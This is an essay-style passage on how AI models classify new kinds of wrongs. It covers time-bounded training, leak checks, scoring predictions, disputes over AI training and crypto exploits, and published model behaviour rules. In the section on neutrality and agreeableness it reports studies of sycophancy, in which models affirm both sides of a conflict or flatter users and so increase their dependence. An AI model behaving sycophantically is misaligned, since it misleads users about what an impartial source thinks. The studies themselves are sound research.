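Dates can also mislead, because a model's knowledge may thin out before or after the cutoff date its developer reports, and because people often signal an outcome in advance. The UK government had announced its plan for a creation offence before the survey of April 2025, Parliament passed the offence that June, and it took effect the following February. A model whose text ends in May 2025 could not have read the finished law but may well have read the plan. Testers should therefore date a case from the first public sign of how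 it would end.

### Models whose text ends in 1913 or 1930

Another remedy is to train a *time-bounded model*, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. Talkie, one of the largest, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its developers avoided using modern AI models to convert scanned pages into text because such models can insert present-day facts when a page is hard to read.

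In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% came from digitised books in Harvard's library, and the rest included parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and other traces of later handling. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the old texts alone, so it contained no modern words.

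A model trained this way can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually teach models to answer questions with examples written by people today or by a modern model, which could introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues required every example answer to come from a document written before 1913 and to use only words from that document, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. The researchers then trained their own 1913 model to write questions for almost 288,000 more answers.

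These models are small because little old text survives in digital form. Luo and colleagues tested them on school science questions, most of which have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

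*Parameters* are the numbers adjusted during training, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. Qwen3-4B has the fewest but was trained on far more text. Some of the gap also comes from modern wording and science in the questions. Even so, if TypewriterLM failed to classify a new act sensibly, the most likely reason would be that it is a weak model. Talkie's developers have released a control model with the same design and training budget as Talkie, but trained on modern web text. If both Talkie and the control failed, Talkie's early cutoff would probably not be the reason.

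### Checking for leaks

Text from after the cutoff can still slip in. One check measures how much a description of a historical event surprises the model:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

If a model assigns a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, its surprisal is 1.5 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues applied this measure to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For time-bounded models, surprisal rose for events after their cutoffs, while for the modern model Llama-3.1-8B it stayed fairly flat across the whole period.

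The researchers also asked the models directly about the events, since a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. For example, Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can identify the US president of 1936, although its training text is supposed to end before 1930. If later news got into the training data, later moral opinions may have too.

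A model can also pass the surprise test and still contain leaks. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts meant to date from before 1840. A first attempt dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model supplied the next one, which began in 1851.

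Liu dated the books again and trained a new model. Relative to a modern model's, its surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, and four other modern models showed no such rise. But Liu also searched the cleaned texts for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not targeted, and found at least four books that appeared to date from after 1840. A medical classic also contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. None of the tests on the model had revealed this material.

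A single late book about the act in question could spoil a moral test, even though a few late books hardly affect an average over thousands of events. Testers should therefore search the training text for that act as well as measuring surprise. Yakura and colleagues warn that later information can also enter through a prompt, a search tool or a safety filter, so testers need to check the whole system.

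### What people learned from a 1930 model

Many people believe that morals have declined, although surveys repeated over the decades suggest that people's ratings of the morals of their own time have stayed fairly stable. Yakura and colleagues studied whether contact with Talkie, a model from 1930, would weaken that belief.

In one study, 240 people in the US and the UK were randomly assigned to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Each participant then predicted how their model would complete four sentences, including one about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. They guessed whether the model would call the situation good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give.

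Before and after the session, participants rated how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from one to seven. Those who used Talkie lowered their average rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who used GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. The Talkie group initially rated people 100 years ago 0.80 points higher than people today, but this gap had disappeared by the end of the session.

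The experiment did not isolate the effect of the cutoff. Talkie is also smaller than GPT-5.5 and writes in an older style, and participants knew they were talking to a historical model. The researchers took the final ratings minutes after the session, so the change may not have lasted.

More importantly for classification, the experiment measured how people changed after encountering a 1930 model, not how well that model extends old categories to new acts. The sentences concerned practices familiar in 1930, and the researchers chose one clear answer for each sentence from several the model produced.

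The materials could still help with such a test. The researchers adapted the sentences from opinion polls, including a 1936 Gallup question about working wives. A tester could ask Talkie, whose training text ends six years before that poll, to predict how the public answered.

### Earlier work and an experiment still to do

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether AI systems could anticipate moral change. They trained two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model answered 5,104 questions, and they summarized its answers in 19 numbers that represented its values, such as how strongly it preferred one moral rule to another.

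In a task called PG-Predict, an algorithm receives information about people's preferences one century at a time and adjusts a model accordingly. The algorithm scores higher when the model's values are closer to those of the historical models, with extra weight on later centuries. The researchers call this a "measure of progress".

ProgressGym is a weak test of whether models can foresee how people will judge new acts. Qiu and colleagues made their historical models by training Llama 3 further on old texts. Their thirteenth-century model had therefore already learned from modern writing, and later training does not reliably remove that knowledge. The answer key also came from other models' values, not from records of what people decided, and the questions covered general moral outlook rather than new acts.

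Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can classify acts whose classification was settled later. Wiretapping would be a suitable case. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court held that federal agents' tapping of phone lines was not a search, partly because the agents had not entered the defendants' property. The court abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Talkie's training text includes court decisions from before 1930, so it may include both the *Olmstead* ruling and Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent. A tester could ask the model which view later judges would adopt.

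Sexual deepfakes are harder to ask Talkie about because the question would have to explain the technology in 1920s terms. The phrase "counterfeit photograph" would probably lead the model to forgery, while "using her portrait without leave" might lead it to New York's 1903 privacy law, which the state passed after a flour company printed a young woman's picture on its advertisements.

More recent cutoffs would reduce that problem. Luo and colleagues mention families of models that financial researchers have trained with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. A tester could ask every model in such a family what kind of wrong it is to make a sexual deepfake. If models with cutoffs before 2017 gave the answer that people later accepted, they would have extended an older category. If only models trained on the later debate gave that answer, repetition would be the better explanation.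 But the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, so failure would again be hard to interpret.

### A score for predictions

Suppose a tester has a suitable model and a later survey. The tester could ask the model for the probability, *p*, that a randomly chosen adult will accept a given classification on a given date. If the survey then finds that a share *q* of adults accept it, the score is the squared gap:

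score = (*p* − *q*)²

A perfect prediction scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1. Meteorologists have judged weather forecasts by a similar rule, the Brier score, since 1950. Because the rule squares the gap, a model gets its best expected score by giving its expected share as the probability, without exaggerating or hedging. A probability 0.2 above or below that share adds 0.04 to the expected score.

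The figures below are invented.

| Classification | Share who later accept it | Model A's prediction | A's score | Model B's prediction | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a game account is theft | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.95 | 0.0225 |
| Making a private sexual deepfake is a sexual offence | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.95 | 0.1225 |
| Copying someone's file is theft | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
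| Average | | | **0.0100** | | **0.0692** |

Model B predicts the majority view correctly all three times, so it would have ranked first on a test that marked only the majority view. But its average score is almost seven times as high as A's because it predicts far more agreement than there is. That score is also worse than the 0.0467 that a model would average by always answering 0.50.

The model's answer can also be compared with opinion at its cutoff. If 45% of people classed private deepfakes as a sexual offence by then, a model that repeated this figure would score 0.0225 on that case. Model A's score of 0.0100 is better, so it would have predicted some of the change in opinion. A good score on one case could be luck, so a real test would need many cases.

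The question put to the model has to be about which classification people will accept. A model's 60% confidence that an act is theft may not be a prediction that 60% of people will agree. A lawyer, similarly, can be sure of a classification that most people would reject. Repeating the question would not estimate the share of people who would agree either, because a model's repeated answers vary much less than different people's answers do.

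Testers should score each classification separately, because someone may regard a deepfake as both a sexual offence and a breach of privacy. They should also choose the survey's wording and date in advance. A question about "likeness" and another about "abuse" could produce different results for the same act. When people are still divided, as they are over voice cloning, a survey can show how divided they are, but not yet which classification will last.

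### When later opinion is mistaken

One objection to using later consensus as the standard is that people can agree on something terrible. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 ruling on forced sterilisation, Justice Holmes argued by analogy that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Only one judge dissented. A model trained on text up to 1900 would have scored well by predicting that American judges would accept this analogy.

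The score would still have measured how well the model predicts what people will accept, as it was designed to. That is useful to someone who wants to know how a court or the public will treat a new act, including someone who hopes to change the outcome. The score does not measure whether the classification is right, so ProgressGym's "measure of progress", which assumes that later values are better, is misleading.

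A model's score also depends on which year's consensus its answer is compared with. For example, a prediction made in 1930 that judges would treat wiretapping as a search would have been wrong under the law of 1940 but right under the law of 1970.

Testers can ask for the model's own classification as well as its prediction, and record both. A model might have predicted that the court would accept Holmes's analogy between compulsory vaccination and forced sterilization, but rejected the analogy itself because a vaccinated person can still have children.

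## What models say while the public is still undecided

Many users ask a model about an act before people have agreed on what to call it. Two such acts are training AI on copyrighted work without permission and taking money through a flaw in a cryptocurrency contract. Critics call both theft, and defenders call both legitimate. Nobody can score a model's classification of either act, because there is no consensus to compare it with. An answer can still mislead, for example by presenting one side's analogy as settled.

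### Training AI on copyrighted work

AI companies copy huge numbers of books, articles and pictures to train models that can compete with the people who made those works. Critics who call this theft argue that a company took something valuable that belonged to someone else, without permission, and made money from it. The comparison to theft has the same weakness as it did with the bootleg Elvis records, because the author still has the work after the company copies it.

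Defenders of training models on copyrighted work often compare it to reading. A novelist can learn from other people's novels without owing royalties, because copyright protects an author's expression and not what a reader learns from it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about this analogy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that children who learn to write well will produce competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a child who learns to write cannot flood the market as a model can. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market, but he thought training without permission would often be unlawful.

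The judges agreed that a model takes something from the books it learns from. Alsup thought the important feature was what the model does with the books, and Chhabria thought it was the effect on the authors' sales. Most of the theft cases were decided by deprivation, which is closer to lost sales but not the same as either feature.

How a company obtained the books is a separate question. Anthropic had downloaded millions of them from pirate sites, and Alsup held that keeping those copies as a permanent library was not fair use. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. It had also bought printed books and scanned them, destroying the paper copies. Someone who asks whether AI training is theft could mean the downloading, the scanning, the training or the model's output, and each has a different best analogy.

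Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, describe the legal status of AI training as still unclear. In 2025 they asked 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (people who research or build AI) whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against this and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were against it and 31% were in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing slow and expensive, and may also profit from building products faster.

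The respondents came from university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, and most lived in Europe. They do not represent any country's population, but the gap between 90% and 4% is wide enough that a better sample would probably still find a majority against. The survey is evidence of broad opposition to training without consent, but it does not show whether people object to it as theft, copyright infringement or unfair treatment of workers, because the question was about permission and did not mention theft.

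### Taking money through a flaw in a contract

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. Someone who finds a flaw can sometimes make the program pay out in a way its developers didn't intend. Some cryptocurrency users defend this by saying "code is law", meaning that everyone who puts money into a contract accepts whatever its code allows.

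Most of the Ethereum community set that principle aside in 2016, after someone used a flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. They agreed to rewrite the blockchain's record and return the money. A minority refused and kept the original record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

Prosecutors have since brought similar disputes to court. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform that let people borrow against the value of their holdings. He used two accounts to make a large bet with himself on the price of Mango's own token, then bought so much of the token on other exchanges that its price rose more than tenfold. He borrowed against the profit on one side of his bet and withdrew the money, and the token's price collapsed. He said publicly that he had used the platform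 as designed, and he returned about $67 million.

A jury convicted Eisenberg on three counts of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the trial judge overturned all three convictions in May 2025. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango Markets, which had no rule against what he did. The judge threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district.

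The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno went on trial in 2025, accused of taking about $25 million from traders on Ethereum. The alleged victims ran bots that watched for other people's pending trades and placed their own trades around them for a profit. Prosecutors said the brothers lured the bots with bait trades, used a software flaw to see the bots' orders early, and rearranged those orders so that the bots bought practically worthless tokens. The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted aggressive traders by using the traders' own kind of tactics. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

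People compare such acts with several older ones.

| Comparison | Feature it relies on | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cards in a casino | The player kept to rules that everyone had accepted | Depositors may have relied on what the authors said the program would do, without reading the code |
| Emptying a faulty cash machine | The taker gains money that the owner loses and never meant to give | A bank's terms forbid this, and Mango Markets had no such terms |
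| Getting a loan with inflated collateral | The lender acts on a false picture of what the collateral is worth | The program checked a market price, and someone really had paid it |

The dispute is about consent, specifically whether someone who puts money into a program consents to its mistakes. Deprivation cannot settle it, because everyone accepts that the victims lost what the defendants gained. Consent was easier to judge in Lakeman's case because nobody thought the RuneScape players had agreed to let him into their accounts.

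Neither prosecution has resolved the question of consent. Eisenberg's acquittal depended on what prosecutors could prove about false statements, and the other case ended in a mistrial, without a verdict. Both sets of charges were for fraud, so a model that cited either case to show that such exploits are theft, or that they are legal, would overstate what that case shows. A model whose training text ends in early 2025 could also wrongly report that Eisenberg's conviction still stands.

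### How one reading becomes the answer

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. This *ambiguity collapse* bypasses the arguments through which people normally work out what the term should mean.

"Ambiguity" here covers two problems. The first is that a term can have several distinct meanings. When someone asks whether AI training is theft, "theft" might mean the criminal offence, copyright infringement or, loosely, any unfair taking. The second is that a term can be vague, like "vehicle" in Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, so that people who agree on its meaning still cannot say whether it covers a particular case. A user who explains that theft means "taking something without consent" has removed the first problem, but may still wonder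 whether copying counts as taking.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give several reasons why models settle on one interpretation. Training tends to reward a single confident interpretation and penalise hedging. Businesses that use models often require a label, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", and chat interfaces encourage people to expect a single answer. Users also leave out details, which models fill in with whatever is most common in the training text. When an act is new, this probably favours the analogy that people have repeated most often, whether or not it is the best.

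People and institutions settle ambiguous terms too. A newspaper columnist may declare that AI training is theft, and a court may rule that it isn't. The paper gives three reasons to worry more about models. Models apply the same tendency to a very large number of questions, people often take their answers as final instead of as one opinion, and users can't appeal an answer as they could a ruling.

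The paper lists nine risks at three levels. The examples in the table apply them to the dispute over AI training.

| Level | Risk | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | A user accepts "it's theft" without comparing training to reading |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Law students get less practice at arguing borderline cases |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | A developer's choices decide what the word covers, instead of courts and public debate |
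| Output | Epistemic narrowing | The user never hears the argument about lost sales |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The answer presents a moral choice as the plain meaning of "theft" |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | Articles and datasets reuse the label until it becomes hard to question |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Most models give the same label, and other views fade |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Authors and programmers get different answers and then talk past each other |
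| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People come to expect a quick answer to every dispute |

Shared meaning can also break down in coalitions that depend on vague language. Authors who want payment and authors who want AI companies to leave their books alone can both support a campaign to "stop the theft". If a model defines theft as unpaid use, the second group may conclude that the campaign doesn't represent them.

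The paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is conceptual, and its most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who asked a panel of models to apply written principles from Anthropic. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios when applying a principle about benefit to humanity. He and colleagues treat this disagreement as a fault and propose to reduce it by rewriting the principles or restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions, and that agreement might be worse because it would make one reading look like the only correct one.

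The theory is hard to test because users may misunderstand one another if models disagree about a word, while other views may be crowded out if models agree. A fair test would need a human baseline. For example, it could compare how many different classifications of AI training a person meets in a week of reading the news with how many they meet in a week of asking a chatbot. The paper also accepts that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, so giving a single answer isn't always a fault.

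Dave Wilner has described a content moderation system that would suit novel acts. A model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. Inconsistency is a defect in most tests of moral judgement, but here it helps identify borderline cases. The system would miss a borderline case that the model judges the same way every time, which is a real risk because models' repeated answers vary so little.

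Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest asking a model which of two decided examples a new case is more like. This would make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but someone would have to choose the examples. A model that had to choose whether Eisenberg was more like a card counter or a bank robber could not answer that both comparisons are poor.

### Too neutral, or too agreeable

A model can avoid false certainty by reporting that opinions differ, but this can also mislead. In Loakman and Lin's survey, the public opposed training without consent by more than 20 to one, so an answer that gave both sides equal space would wrongly suggest an even split. A more accurate answer would say that most people seem to object but have not agreed on whether the wrong is theft.

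Models sometimes withhold verdicts in ordinary conversation. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models Reddit posts without instructions, about a fifth of the answers contained no verdict. The posts described private quarrels, where tact may be appropriate, so the figure does not show how often models withhold verdicts on public disputes.

The user's framing can also determine the model's answer. An illustrator may ask how to respond to a company that "stole" her drawings, while an engineer at the company asks how to explain that training on public images is "just learning". A sycophantic model will confirm both analogies, and each user will think an impartial source agreed.

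Cheng, Yu and colleagues measured this kind of *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *ELEPHANT* (2025). They presented moral conflicts to eleven models, once from each side, and the models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. This is close to the 45% that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured in a small Google model before they trained it further. The conflicts were mostly between individuals. Models might affirm both sides less often in public controversies, because developers train them to be careful with these, or more often, because each side has more ready-made arguments for a model to repeat.

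The phrasing of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked models about dilemmas in two opposite forms, either whether to do something or whether to refrain from it. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no" in a way that people were not, so their advice could reverse with the wording. A user who asks whether it is wrong to exploit a flaw in a contract could therefore get different advice from one who asks whether it is acceptable, and either answer might sound confident.

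An easy check is to ask the model both the illustrator's and the engineer's version of the question. If it classifies AI training as theft for the illustrator and as learning for the engineer, it has followed the framing. If it gives both the same answer, the user's wording did not produce that answer, though it may still be one-sided.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI updated its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI's models should approach questions objectively by default but can take a side when asked. The models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (roughly, "OpenAI updates GPT behaviour rules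 around five core values"), adds that users and developers can request a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one by guessing what the user prefers.

Under these rules, a model can write the best case that the company stole the illustrator's drawings if she asks for it. The model should not assume she wants her side argued just because she uses the word "stole" while asking for advice.

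OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". But the Spec limits that judgement. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". A model can help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

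The same distinction applies to public opinion. A model might predict, perhaps correctly, that most people will one day classify contract exploits as theft. On this principle, it could share that prediction with a user who asked, but should not say that people already agree.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that the Spec's wording leaves room for interpretation. When it used a model to rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, it noted that one sentence, about fulfilling requests from any point on "the opinion spectrum", could support different rankings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the same problem, which here occurs in a text meant to guide models through disagreement. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

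Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) similarly directs its model Claude to give balanced information in neutral terms on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This reticence is meant for questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Anthropic does not want Claude to present false balance when the evidence is clear.

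The constitution says that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving", so Claude may reach moral views that its developers did not foresee. But Anthropic also wants Claude to behave conventionally by default, and to treat a conclusion that conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning may have gone wrong. Claude therefore has some room to form an original view of a novel act, but much less room to depart from convention in its own behavior.

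Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but on the two disputes here, the documents would probably lead to similar answers. Under both, a model first has to decide whether a question is contested, and that depends on how it divides the question up. Most people seem to agree that companies should get consent before training, but whether training without it is theft remains open. A model that treated these as one question would either hedge about consent or sound certain about theft.

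### Predicting which new uses people will accept

People's verdicts can be fairly predictable even before they settle on a classification. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans, matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each participant considered 12 of these. For each one, they ticked any of five qualities that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability), then rated its acceptability from one to seven. Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch scored lowest, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01.

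The researchers predicted each item's average rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality, using an equation fitted to the other 99 items. These predictions explained 91.4% of the variation between items. Predictions based only on risk and benefit explained 69.6%, so people seem to weigh other qualities too.

For uses by organisations, the fitted equation was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

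Suppose a company answers customers' calls in the cloned voice of an actor, and 50% of people find this risky, 40% beneficial, 60% dishonest, 50% unnatural and 30% less accountable (these figures are invented). The predicted rating is 2.55, well below the neutral point of four. If the company announces that the voice is synthetic, and the share who find the practice dishonest falls to 20%, the predicted rating rises to 3.46, which is still on the unacceptable side.

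The fit may overstate the support for the theory, because people who dislike a practice are likely to tick more bad qualities. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted each item with those of people who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then explained a still substantial 46.6% of the variation. The high figures are also for average ratings. Differences between the items accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so the equation predicts the average view of a public much better than the view of any one person.

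More importantly for classification, the five qualities don't include consent or loss. If people chose the same qualities for a company that had licensed the actor's voice and one that had not, the equation would give both the same rating. A model that used this method could correctly predict that people will object to a practice without identifying what kind of wrong they think it is.

People with more experience of AI were also somewhat more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22. For personal uses, the typical correlation between experience of a particular use and acceptance of it was 0.34. Familiarity may make people more tolerant, or tolerant people may try more things, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. If familiarity matters, some of the objection to a new act may fade as the act becomes common, even if what made people object hasn't changed. Objections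 can also grow, as when lawmakers came to treat sexual deepfakes more severely as the tools spread.

### Whether models influence the consensus

Comparing a model's answer with later public opinion assumes that the opinion formed independently of the model. That assumption weakens as more people ask models for moral advice.

A chatbot's advice can change people's moral judgements even when the advice is arbitrary. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these arguments, then asked them to judge such a dilemma themselves. Participants tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% thought they would have given the same answer without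 reading the argument.

Agreeable models can also make people more certain of their opinions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

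These experiments measured judgements about a familiar dilemma or a personal quarrel soon after a single exposure. Neither tested whether people adopt a model's name for a new kind of wrong or still use it a month later. People may be easier to influence about contract exploits than about sacrificing lives, because fewer already have a firm view. But they also hear from courts, journalists and friends, whose influence may outweigh a chatbot's.

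Researchers could test more directly whether models affect which name becomes standard. They could randomly assign people to discuss the Mango Markets case with a model that calls it theft, one that calls it fair play, or one that sets out both analogies, and ask them several weeks later what kind of act it was. Large differences between the groups would be evidence that models can have this effect.

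Models can also influence the law more directly, when judges consult them. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in the dispute over the sunken trampoline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an animal cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether being shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat harms a dog. If a judge used a model's answer to decide that an exploit was theft, the ruling would enter the training text of later models. A tester might then treat the ruling as evidence of what people had concluded independently of models.

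Predictions of public opinion are hard to score when the model's answers can influence that opinion. Suppose a popular model predicts that 70% of people will classify contract exploits as theft, and also describes these exploits as theft in its answers to millions of users. If a survey later finds 70%, the model may have predicted public opinion well, or its answers may have partly produced it. Testers could reduce the problem by scoring a model that its developer never released. They could also survey people who have not asked a chatbot about the act, but those people may differ from everyone else in other ways.

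### Committing early or holding back

The strongest reason to commit to a classification early is that victims need help before the law is ready. Someone whose money has disappeared from a smart contract needs to know whether to call the police, a lawyer or the people who run the platform, and each will ask what happened. Advice that sets out three theories of consent and recommends none of them would not help them much. Staying silent also favours whoever benefits from the new act, as when companies kept training AI models while people debated whether the training was theft.

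A name can also make a harm easier to discuss. People who know the word "deepfake" can compare experiences and campaign for a law. A model that consistently identified the same pattern in many users' complaints could help them describe it sooner.

An early label can be wrong, however. As Eisenberg's acquittal shows, calling someone a thief may accuse them of a crime that no court will find they committed. A broad label also covers more than its users intend. If copying a work for analysis without permission is theft, the charge might cover search engines and academic research as well as chatbots. A label becomes hard to correct once it has spread through articles, datasets and later models.

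Courts have ways to limit this harm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who decide cases *narrowly*, addressing only the dispute in front of them, and *shallowly*, avoiding grand theories. Courts can also decline to rule on a controversy that has not yet matured. The English appeal judges ruled narrowly when they held that RuneScape gold could be stolen and left other game assets for later.

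A model could use the same method. If a user asks about Mango Markets, the model could answer that Eisenberg took money that depositors had not meant to give him, that many people would consider this wrong, and that the dispute is about whether the depositors had accepted the risk by using the platform. This answer doesn't require the model to classify every exploit, and it is more useful than bare neutrality because it identifies the fact that the classification depends on, which users can then check for in other cases.

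Much of the disagreement about early commitment comes from treating an assistant's actions and its assertions alike. Suppose a user asks for help with draining a contract through a flaw. Let *p* be the probability that doing so is wrong, *H* the harm done if the assistant helps with a wrongful exploit, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate request, for example from a security researcher. Refusing has the lower expected cost when:

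*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

If wrongly helping would do nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing, the assistant should refuse whenever *p*, the probability that the exploit is theft, is above 0.1. But a probability of 0.1 doesn't justify telling the user that exploiting contracts is theft, so an assistant can act cautiously long before it has grounds to assert a classification. The calculation leaves out other options, such as helping the researcher report the flaw without taking any money, which would often be better than refusing or complying.

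A model can also recommend a classification because it is useful in practice, without endorsing it as an explanation of the wrong. For example, if a victim wanted a sexual deepfake removed from X in 2024, the best response would have been to recommend a copyright complaint, because X acted on those much faster, and to say that copyright has little to do with why the image was wrong.
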